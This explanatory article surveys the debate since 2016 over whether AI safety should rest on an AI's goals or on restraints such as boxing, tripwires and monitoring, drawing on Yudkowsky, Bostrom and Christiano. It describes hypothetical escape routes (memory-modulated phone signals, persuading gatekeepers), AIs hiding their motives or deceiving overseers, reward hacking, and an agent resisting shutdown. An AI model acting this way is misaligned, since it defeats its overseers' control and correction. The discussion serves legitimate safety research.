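# Critiques since 2016 of the doctrine that AI safety must come from goals, not restraints

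## The doctrine that an AI must be safe by its goals

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its early literature was about a hypothetical machine that could plan and act in the world better than any person, and where the safety of such a machine should come from. Designers can try to shape its motivation, meaning what its design and training dispose it to pursue or avoid. Or they can put it under restraint, meaning any measure that limits what an AI can do regardless of its motivation, such as cutting it off from networks, narrowing its access to tools and data, monitoring it, or keeping a way to shut it down. Restraint usually needs overseers, the people and tools (including other AI systems) that check and limit the AI.

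The goals-not-restraints doctrine is the view that an advanced AI must be safe through its motivations, with restraints only as a backup. Early writers on the subject mostly put motivation first. Since 2016 critics have called this ranking premature. They say it assumed a single, vastly superhuman first system, and that restraints on systems closer to the human level can work, gain time and follow ordinary engineering practice. The texts behind the doctrine are more careful than the slogan people often shorten it to, that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves.

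### From Friendly AI to the control problem

The earliest full statement of the doctrine was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He argued that a solution could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such solutions might work very well in the short term, but they would fail utterly in the long term because the AI might improve far past the human level. He also argued that designers should assume nobody can constrain an AI by force.

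Yudkowsky called that assumption conservative in the engineer's sense. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the planned traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the planned traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He also justified the assumption by the stakes. A few million lives depend on an AI that runs traffic control, and billions depend on a transhuman AI, so by strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the transhuman AI deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not insist on the strict arithmetic, but he did maintain that planners should weigh stakes as well as probabilities.

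He called the opposite approach the "adversarial attitude", in which people imagine an AI as a human who might rebel and pile safeguards on safeguards against events that could only happen long after the AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. His reason was that an AI that can rewrite its own code can also remove any rule its programmers added from outside, so the only features that last are the ones it would put back if somebody deleted them. His example was Gandhi, who was free to choose evil but had no reason to, given what he already cared about. An AI with full access to its own goals should be in the same position.

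Yudkowsky anticipated the complaint that this leaves people defenseless. He answered that a Friendly AI should itself agree that safeguards are necessary, since a stray burst of radiation or a programming error could turn it into something it would now regard as unfriendly. He therefore kept safeguards in the 2001 text, as a joint project of the programmers and a cooperative AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the standard terms for this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided methods of control into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Similar terms had already appeared in the keywords of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong's study of confined systems that only answer questions, which list "motivational control" and "capability control". Armstrong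 judged such oracles strictly safer than general AIs, though not particularly safe.

Bostrom's capability-control methods include boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires, and he found a flaw in each. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* describes the methods one by one.

- Boxing cuts the AI off from the world. Yet a sealed machine might emit radio waves merely by moving electrons through its circuits in the right pattern. A metal cage stops that leak and leaves the designers wondering how many similar ones they have missed. Human gatekeepers are also open to persuasion.
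- Incentives reward the AI for cooperating. They presuppose a balance of power, and they only work on an AI that wants something its overseers can give or withhold, so they are not restraints in the strict sense.
- Stunting limits the AI's faculties or information. Too little of it leaves an AI clever enough to improve itself, and too much leaves ordinary dumb software.
- Tripwires shut the system down at signs of danger. Bostrom valued them during development and doubted them against a full superintelligence. He added that they achieve nothing if impatient managers simply switch the system back on.

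Bostrom therefore saw physical confinement as a supplement to the main precautions. An AI that prefers not to cause harm will tend not to cause it, and its skill then benefits everyone. But Bostrom also had doubts about motivation selection, because he thought that writing down the right rules or values directly might be impossible.

Some readers disagreed at once. The guide quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wondered why people could not cut the power, at the power station if necessary, and Kevin Kelly, who thought that people would simply reprogram an AI whose decisions they disliked. It also reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that shared institutions keep the peace among neighbors who do not share values, and could do the same for AIs. The guide's own commentary says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer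 may meanwhile release an unconstrained one. But it adds that this "might be too pessimistic", since a controlled AI might still do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation, and much of the later criticism developed this idea.

### Three design rules and the argument from search

In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky turned the doctrine into rules for designers on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The most general is the *Non-Adversarial Principle*: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the range of tasks people can.) If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If the AI is not ready for the internet, they should first ask how to build one that would not try to do anything there even if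 connected. Yudkowsky argues partly that designers are responsible for everything that happens inside the computer, because it follows from what they built. If a program tries to hurt them, that is their own doing, whether or not it succeeds.

The main argument treats an AI with a task as searching through possible strategies for one whose consequences fit the task. Told to put a strawberry on a plate, it looks for a course of action that ends with a strawberry on the plate. Suppose something in its task gives it a reason to reach the internet, and its designers have disconnected it. They are then running a search for ways onto the internet and relying on it to find none, so they list the routes they can think of and block each one. The barrier holds only if their blocks cover every workable route the AI can find, which becomes less likely the wider its search is compared with theirs. Yudkowsky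 mentions an AI that produces mobile-phone signals by modulating its memory accesses, and one that talks its operators into letting it out. He notes that neither is truly unexpected, because people can think of any route they can write down. Even if the designers had blocked every route, they would find it hard to be confident that they had.

He also claims that the designers have made a mistake even if the AI's search for escape routes finds nothing, because they have used computing power on a process that works against them.

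The worry about unlisted routes depends on how well the AI can search for them compared with its overseers. If the overseers have had more time and better tools, and can look at least as widely, the worry shrinks to the ordinary condition of computer security, where defenders sometimes miss a hole, then find and patch it. The claim about the mistake does not depend on the AI's strength. It is a good reason to prefer a well-motivated AI to a hostile one in a box, which few people would dispute, but it does not help anyone decide where to put effort while nobody knows how to build the well-motivated one.

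The *Non-Adversarial Principle* concedes that nobody knew how to stop the searches people want an AI to run from leading to subsearches they don't want. It calls this "a major open problem". For example, a smart enough agent whose goal is to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. If designers block that line of reasoning at one point, it tends to come back at another.

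A second rule is that designers should work on an AI's goals before its restraints. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky wrote that the first line of defense is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and that boxing or blocked internet access should count only as backstops. He wanted designers to begin by thinking as if these measures did not exist, "so that we aren't distracted".

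The third rule is a test. *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, by Yudkowsky, asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be bad, the design has a bug, however unlikely the supposition. Yudkowsky compares this with NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century. Likewise, an AI's safety should not depend on guesses about what it cannot find out or do.

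His example is a plan in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button. The plan assumes that no gain will happen faster than they can react. In a design that passes the test, the AI would detect any new capability that nobody had approved and pause until somebody approved it. It would also act only on kinds of plan that its users had allowed, rather than on any they had not forbidden, so suddenly gaining many new options would make no difference. The idea goes back to 2001, when Yudkowsky proposed checking whether an AI would still decide well if half its mind were shut down, it had false information and deliberate bugs, and all its safeguards were off.

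The comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* contain an early, short version of the later dispute. A reader named Paul asked whether a system made of many parts, or a world with many AIs, must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He wrote that this would be nice to have but ambitious, and that he did not expect massive differences in power to arise unnoticed. Whether to design for them therefore depended on how plausible they were, which was an empirical question. He also thought one could say fairly precisely how small a difference must be to be safe. A respondent argued that a system that becomes unsafe when one part outgrows another ought to detect this and shut itself down, and pressed Paul to name the mechanism that would otherwise keep things safe. A third reader pointed out that Paul had called the case unlikely, not safe. Paul was addressing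 what will probably happen, while the respondent was addressing what a sound design must survive.

### Rank and reliance

None of these texts tells designers to leave out restraints. In the *Non-Adversarial Principle* Yudkowsky compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, the concrete structure around the reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down. They do not plan for the core to melt down on Tuesday and count on the shell to make that acceptable. He would disconnect an AI under development from the internet however safe its design seemed, and would then go on designing as if the connection might come back at any moment. If the AI did try to escape, its makers should be astonished, and should go looking for the assumption that had failed. (Nuclear engineers count the shell as one layer in a defense in depth, several protective layers arranged so that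 safety survives the failure of some of them, so the comparison has a reading less favorable to his ranking.)

Yudkowsky describes the procedure in two passes. Designers first assume that every restraint will fail, and build an AI that stays harmless or fails safely anyway. Then they assume that this has gone wrong, and add whatever fallbacks are realistic against an AI of realistic power, such as a metal cage around the hardware and no phone masts nearby. In this second pass, they may use estimates of what the AI can and cannot do. He and his critics therefore disagree about which kind of measure should get attention first, and whether a plan may depend on a restraint holding. *Option control*, a later essay that redraws Bostrom's division, takes a position in between. It treats limits on an AI's options as very important to examine even for superintelligence, but allows that some control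 of motivation may also be necessary.

MIRI's 2016 research program took the same position. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called solutions "unsatisfactory in the long term" if they critically depend on a system's ignorance of a discoverable fact or its inability to think of a strategy. They reasoned that if safety methods stop working as systems get smarter, a gap opens between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently with it. The paper does not say so, but anyone in a hurry would then be tempted to choose efficiency over safety.

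They also argued that greater ability can make a system worse at what its makers intend. If a program that learns a video game by maximizing its score finds a glitch worth more points, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A smarter program finds more glitches. One that understands its programmers well enough to know that they would repair a faulty objective has an incentive to hide the fault. The eight research topics that Taylor and colleagues proposed therefore deal with what systems learn and aim at. Even "informed oversight" is about how to train a system to help its overseers judge it. Some of the topics are meant to make a system with slightly wrong objectives less likely to do damage, so this form of the doctrine did not require perfect goals. The words "in the long term" also leave room for restraints in the short term, a concession that the critics later emphasized.

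### The premises under attack

The rules assume that designers will face a system far more capable than its overseers. The search argument needs this gap, and the 2001 table of conservative assumptions makes it enormous by giving the AI its own advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom likewise wrote mostly about an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. He remarked that weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. Most of the critics focus on the systems this leaves out, which are strong enough to do harm but not so strong that restraint is hopeless.

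In this picture the system also arrives suddenly and alone. Yudkowsky assumed by default a single "seed" AI built to improve itself, and told designers to plan for it to reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. He insisted that such a rapid rise was the most likely course as well as the prudent assumption. The speed became the subject of a long debate. His case depends less on the AI being alone than one might expect. His table lists a population of diverse AIs as the harder assumption, because one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity.

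The doctrine also holds that failure is final. The table's phrase is "Get it right the first time", meaning that the first version can have no unrecoverable errors. Bostrom explained why cautious trials would not help. Engineers test most technologies in the laboratory, release them gradually and stop if something goes wrong, but an AI that can plan may behave well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise, so its good record proves little. The premise that failure is final matters a great deal because people can learn from an occasional breach of a barrier only if they survive it. If they would not survive, the barrier is nearly worthless as a main defense.

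Another premise is that nobody can verify a barrier against a stronger mind. But according to the same table, designers should assume that the AI's thinking is opaque and that the AI would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thoughts. If so, its overseers cannot verify its goals either, and the difficulty of checking is not by itself a reason to rank goals above restraints. The doctrine's defenders can reply that good goals keep working as the AI grows stronger, whereas a barrier gets weaker by comparison, but this argument holds only if the goals were right to begin with.

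The last premise, that work on restraints draws effort away from work on goals, has the least support. Yudkowsky stated it in half a sentence. Bostrom worried that confinement might encourage a false sense of security, but thought people could avoid this by treating confinement as an extra precaution. Neither gave an example of this happening, and in 2016 there was hardly any work on restraining advanced AI to take one from.

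A defender can also say that these premises were meant as conservative design assumptions as well as forecasts. A bridge designer who plans for ten times the usual traffic is not proved wrong when traffic is ordinary. On this reading, critics have to show that planning for the extreme case is a mistake, either because nobody can meet the standard or because the effort leaves likelier dangers unattended. Showing that a slower or gentler course is more likely is not enough. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2001 that it is always possible to make engineering assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

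## The case for planning around systems built like today's

In a November 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment, Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that safety researchers should plan first for an AI built with existing methods. He used "prosaic" for advanced AI that comes from scaling and refining known machine learning, without new insight into how intelligence works. Developers would take a familiar learning algorithm, give it far more computing power, adjust its settings, and find that it could do what people do. Aligning such a system means getting it to try to do what its operators want.

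### Why prosaic AI deserves priority

Christiano put the chance of this path above 10%. He did not say it was the most likely one, but argued that it was the best case to work on.

Christiano argued that superhuman prosaic AI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. Developers could reward things they could easily calculate, such as profit, but had no way to reward a program for carrying out human wishes. He imagined a company run solely by such a program to maximize profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also sway government policy, or extort and manipulate people. Its shareholders could still collect the proceeds as long as they kept effective control of its computing hardware and reward signal, and the law could govern such companies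 while they were weak. But as AI improved, the companies would become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Christiano thus accepted that control of the hardware and reward signal could restrain AI, but only up to some level of capability.

Christiano also considered deliberately handicapping AI or not letting it act on its own. He thought people could probably manage this, but he worried about competition. Anyone who handicapped their AI less would gain an economic advantage, and a few such defectors with very powerful AI could overtake everyone else. His concern was therefore that people would remove the restraints themselves, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument from search the AI finds a way out that its designers overlooked.

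Research on this case could also start at once. In 2016 people could already write code that might become a prosaic AI if they ran it with enough computing power, but nobody could write code for an aligned one. Waiting would not help much, since builders would learn little they don't already know from an AI that involves no new ideas. Christiano also estimated how much not knowing the details could slow the work. If the most likely version of some crucial detail has probability *p*, then knowing the answer in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, because researchers could bet on that version. With four equally likely designs, knowing the right one would make the work at most four times faster. He added that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and that an early arrival made the prosaic route more probable. Even if a new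 idea did turn up, the resulting AI would probably use many of the same techniques.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align a prosaic AI, and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence had to come first. Christiano answered that such a claim is very hard to establish because it must rule out every solution anyone might find. He compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a given computer system. Yudkowsky's case against boxes relies on the same difficulty. If the problem was insoluble, Christiano wanted strong evidence early, because the world would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems.

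### Each system checks the next

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test asks whether a design would stay safe if the AI could suddenly do anything. In a 2017 exchange, Christiano told Yudkowsky that before anyone tries to produce an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can produce one with an IQ of 199. Under Christiano's standard, a safety method has to work for the next system, with help from the systems before it. This reasoning is a form of induction, which proves a first case and then a step from each case to the next.

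Three imaginary models, loosely based on a training method that Christiano calls iterated amplification, can illustrate this. Model A writes software less well than a professional. Programmers can read all its work, and they correct and train it until they are satisfied that it is trying to help. Model B is about as good as a professional. To train B, a programmer uses several copies of A to check B's code. The copies run tests, trace what each piece of code affects and look for reasons to reject it. No single copy could have written the code, but the programmer and the copies can judge it together, given plenty of time. Model C is better than any professional, so the programmer uses copies of B to check its work. The programmer can no longer confirm much of what those copies report, so trust in C depends on B being honest, and trust in B depended on A.

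Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each of its three steps (people training A, A helping with B, B helping with C) has a 95% chance of preserving good motivation, independently of the others. The chance that C has good motivation is then 0.95³, about 86%. After 20 steps, it is 36%. A long chain therefore needs either very reliable steps or checks that also catch faults from earlier steps.

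Yudkowsky criticized the idea in detail in a 2018 exchange with Christiano published by MIRI. He argued first that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Similarly, he argued, if many small agents each spend a day on a fragment of a task, and none of them understands what they are doing together, their good intentions have no influence on the purpose of that work. He asked how agents able to learn algebra in a day could together invent an advanced technique for training neural networks, unless they were carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence without understanding it. Christiano agreed that good agents can carry out a bad process, but claimed that misalignment comes from specific pressures in how a system optimizes. He therefore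 thought developers should start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that add ability without adding the pressures. He said he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be split into pieces, and he wanted experiments to settle the question.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which Christiano used as his model. In AlphaGo, a search through possible moves makes the current player stronger, a network learns to imitate the stronger player, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so each round has an outside standard to correct it. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an AI is trying to help.

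The chain can also break when a checker sees that the work is good but misses what else is in it. It is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Christiano wanted a smarter overseer that could see into the weaker system's workings, and ways to find the situations where a system would behave badly. He admitted that both were hard problems, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

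Another objection is the amount of human time required. Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million predictors of human behavior, so that at least one would be faithful, and eliminating the others by testing their predictions against real people. Yudkowsky calculated how long a dishonest predictor could survive. Suppose it shifts one millionth of its probability onto messages that serve its own ends. Each test then cuts its odds against an honest predictor by one part in a million. A million tests reduce the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes seven million tests, each of which requires a person to think for a day. Christiano believed that a better procedure could manage with a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor, though he had grown pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons. In general, he thought even a tenfold slowdown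 "almost totally doomed", while Yudkowsky would have tolerated a slowdown of about 20 times.

Even if each model can reliably check the next, the process may be too slow. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that the AI research assistants the company plans to use for alignment would also speed up AI progress in general. The plan would then work only if making AI safe takes very little extra work, or if the careful developer has a large lead. The older model would also be no use as a checker if capability jumped far enough from one model to the next, though Christiano's later essay on takeoff speeds argued that such a jump was unlikely.

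Christiano does not, however, advocate boxes. In a 2018 essay clarifying the term "AI alignment", he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motives, so an aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction or make a mistake. He distinguished alignment from the broader "control problem" of how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operators'. Alignment removes the difference, so the term excludes techniques like putting the AI in a really secure box. He reported "a tentative consensus" in favor of the alignment approach.

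Christiano kept the doctrine's preference for motivation over restraint but weakened the premises behind it. If AI arrives as a series of similar systems, designers need not start with a method that would work at any level of capability, and overseers need not supervise a far more capable system without help. Defenders of restraints can use the same facts, since trusted earlier models could also guard a confined system, though Christiano does not make that argument.

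### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

Five months before his essay, Christiano and his co-authors had taken a similar approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They treated safety as the prevention of accidents, cases where designers had an objective in mind but the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

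"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems and illustrates them with a robot that cleans offices. The robot may knock over a vase because that way is quicker (side effects), or shut off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). While learning, it may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits that worked well in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

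Much of the paper is about what a system learns to aim at, but it also covers restraints and doesn't rank one approach above the other. Programmers can make a robot helicopter override its learned behavior and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A drone can experiment freely when it is high enough for someone to have time to rescue it. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, might keep an agent from tampering with its reward. Designers can also plant weaknesses that a well-motivated agent would leave alone, and stop the agent if it exploits one.

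Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that these restraints have limits. A fixed override works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. Yudkowsky had objected to lists of blocked escape routes for much the same reason, but he was concerned with a superhuman adversary, and here a complicated environment is enough to make the list fail. A sandbox will not catch every bug. A capable agent might recognize a planted weakness, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

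The paper's larger disagreement with the doctrine is about how much harm a failure would do. It expected developers of fairly simple systems to find and fix many faults as they went along, without too much harm, but warned that this could become harder with more capable agents. Where faults can be fixed this way, a restraint that sometimes fails is still worth having. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the paper's five problems with real cases to look for aspects of the danger that such frameworks overlook.

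### Methods that work until they don't

MIRI replies that success with weak systems may be little evidence about strong ones. Its fullest version of this argument is *AGI Ruin*, a revision of a list that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. *AGI Ruin* argues that developers have to train an AI while it could not kill them even if it wanted to, and then rely on it when it could. Some problems will first appear after that change. For example, an AI cannot deceive its overseers about its motives until it is capable enough. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of the others appear later. An AI also cannot weigh a real chance to overpower its makers until it has one.

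Researchers can stage such a chance in a toy setting and train the AI to refuse it. Yudkowsky expected this to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence. He allowed that staging problems early would help if researchers could foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that carried over. His main evidence is human evolution, since natural selection favored people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception. Nate Soares of MIRI uses the same example in *A central AI alignment problem* to argue that alignment that looked sound before an AI's capabilities began to generalize fails to generalize with them.

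Part of this reply holds even if progress is gradual. An AI's capabilities can grow in small steps while its best strategy changes abruptly once it could win. Model B might behave well in every test, while a slightly more capable Model C might not. The evolutionary evidence is weaker, because natural selection had no breeder checking each generation with the help of the previous one. Evolution is a single case without such checks, so it can't show how often a process with them would fail.

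MIRI also argued that a safe but weak system achieves too little, since it does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. In the same text, MIRI says boxing can work only on "relatively weak AGIs", because human operators are not secure systems. Critics who want to box roughly human-level systems can accept most of that claim.

Opinion did not divide neatly by employer. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI when he compared plans for systems built with current machine learning in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He judged them on whether the training objective is right, whether the trained system pursues it, and whether the method can compete on training cost and performance. The dispute was not about the stakes either. Christiano began *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and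 irreversibly disempowering humanity.

The leading systems of late 2026 fit the prosaic picture well, as far as outsiders can judge from what developers publish. They are large neural networks, and each generation has come mostly from more computing power, more data, more reinforcement learning and many refinements, with no accepted theory of intelligence behind them. New versions follow one another within months, so a slightly weaker predecessor is usually available as a checker. (How well a weaker model can check a stronger one is a separate question, which experimenters have begun to measure.)

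The fit is looser in how the systems learn. Christiano expected training to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, whereas language models first learn to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. In 2018 Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably have to be smarter than any human to pass a strict test of imitating one. Language models learned to write convincingly like people well before that point, which counts against his estimate. But this does not show that they meet his further demand, that the imitation preserve a person's goodness and contain nothing harmful that a tester would miss.

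*Foom & Doom 2* argues that imitation makes it easy to get helpful and honest behavior from language models, but predicts that developers will move to "brain-like AGI", whose competence would come entirely from reinforcement learning. If that happens, a good record with language models will be weak evidence about their successors, and the last language model in the chain may have to check an unfamiliar kind of system.

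## Whether the first dangerous AI would be far ahead of everything else

People can use each AI to help check the next only if every new system is a modest advance on the last. The early texts instead assumed that a single system would surpass the human level before anyone could react. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it the takeoff, and Yudkowsky was already debating its speed with Robin Hanson in 2008.

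### What counts as a slow takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. In the summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling.

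Output that doubles in *T* years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. That is about 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth at about six times today's rate, followed by faster growth. Bostrom would probably have called it moderate. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, because weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time a superintelligent one arrived.

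### The slightly worse system that comes first

Christiano mainly argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one that would already change the world almost as much. He reasoned that developers try to make AI useful, so they will pick up any very useful ability as early as they can, even at some expense or loss of speed. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could have raised half that sum six months earlier to train an AI that would only transform it, and could have collected six months of enormous profits. Each new system therefore enters a world where people already use others nearly as strong.

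This would help overseers a good deal. They could practice on AIs that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behavior, and see failures while they were still small. Governments would have some time to respond. Overseers could also check each AI with others almost as capable, so the capability gap that matters would be the one between neighboring systems, which is much smaller than the gap between a superintelligence and an unaided person. Christiano did warn that all this might take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to use the time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth so much more to safety than time before it that people should be willing to give up some of the earlier time to get it.

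In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized an older picture that he called the "brain in a box" scenario. In this scenario, AI has little effect on the world for years, and then one group switches on a single system that is about as capable as a person at everything and soon becomes far more capable. Garfinkel found this an odd way for a technology to arrive. Machines had so far gained some human abilities long before others, so by the time one system matched people at everything, the world would already contain many AIs that surpassed them at particular things. Developers would also have met milder forms of the safety problems and had ordinary reasons to fix them. He complained that the classic texts contained much more argument about what a human-level system would do next than about why it would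 appear in a world so little changed by AI.

He was right that AI would be widely used and built by many companies before such a system existed. But one AI could still get far ahead of the others, which is the possibility Yudkowsky defended.

### Chain reactions, chimpanzees and secrets

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat and then argued with him about it (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky granted that breakthroughs have precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. He argued that the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was still useless an hour before it became self-sustaining, even though it was almost there. He added that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were a kite and several gliders, not powered airplanes that flew 80% slower, and that nobody ran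 a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

In the reactor example, if each nuclear fission causes on average *m* further fissions, the reaction changes by a factor of *mⁿ* over *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size if *m* is 0.999, and grows to about 22,000 times that size if *m* is 1.001. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold, so that only a month, or an hour, might separate an AI that is mediocre at improving itself from one that is great at it.

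Christiano replied that people are already improving AI, so a self-improving system adds to existing progress. When it overtakes the human researchers, it contributes about as much as they do, so total progress is about twice as fast as before. If some system could become vastly more capable within a day, he argued, a system years earlier could have done so within a month, and would have done it first. The reactor example partly supports him. A pile of uranium with an outside source of neutrons gives off more neutrons as *m* approaches 1, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used this rise to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, even though the threshold was sharp.

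Yudkowsky's favorite case was the human species. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, and that traits nobody is optimizing can change abruptly, whereas AI developers will optimize usefulness directly. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might go differently, and that the human case still proves a fairly small set of changes can open up a great many abilities at once. According to a comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the dispute depends on whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which one evolutionary transition can't settle. If they would, simple changes might do something similar for neural networks. If only complicated changes would, there is less reason to expect researchers to stumble on them.

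They also disagreed about whether heavy investment in AI would make a large jump less likely. Christiano thought large jumps happen in neglected areas, because in a crowded field somebody has already made the easy improvements. On his account, AlphaGo looked like a jump because Go had passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory. In a follow-up conversation a few days later, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky overestimated the size of that jump. Yudkowsky answered that inventions often come from outside the areas where most people are working. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who spent very little compared with everyone else working on ways to travel. He thought a trillion dollars might go into AI while the dangerous system grew out of an odd prototype that nobody else had funded.

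He also rejected world output as a measure, because regulation would keep even very good AI from raising it. He said that designing a vaccine already took a day, while getting permission to sell it took years. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a similar criticism. The criticism is fair, but it makes his view hard to test, because it implies that the world would look much the same before a fast takeoff as before a slow one.

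### Predictions that came due

Throughout the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky wanted credit when events surprised other people, he had to say beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims were about what happens once AI is well past the human level, and that earlier developments would be uneven and hard to predict. They managed to find one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students.

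Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. They bet reputation, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, because he had thought it twice as likely. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

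Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), systems from both companies then solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's result. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its answers, outside the official process. A commenter under Christiano's post reports that the public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and that Christiano confirmed it.

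Yudkowsky therefore won, but the bet is weaker evidence about takeoff than its fame suggests. Christiano had explained in advance that theorem proving had drawn little investment and had no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would reveal little about crowded fields. He had also said that he would update less if the winner could not solve the hardest problems, and neither system solved the sixth. Google had scored 28 points a year earlier with a more specialized system and more time. A rise from 28 to 35 is fast progress through the human range, which counts against someone who expected it to take longer, but it is not a jump from no ability to superhuman ability.

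An older remark by Yudkowsky supports the opposite view. In March 2016, commenting on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he imagined an AI that could pass a no-holds-barred Turing test, covering every human ability that an examiner can test in an hour of conversation. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it still continued two years later. He would even be shocked if anyone built such an AI before the end of the world, because an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human in that test.

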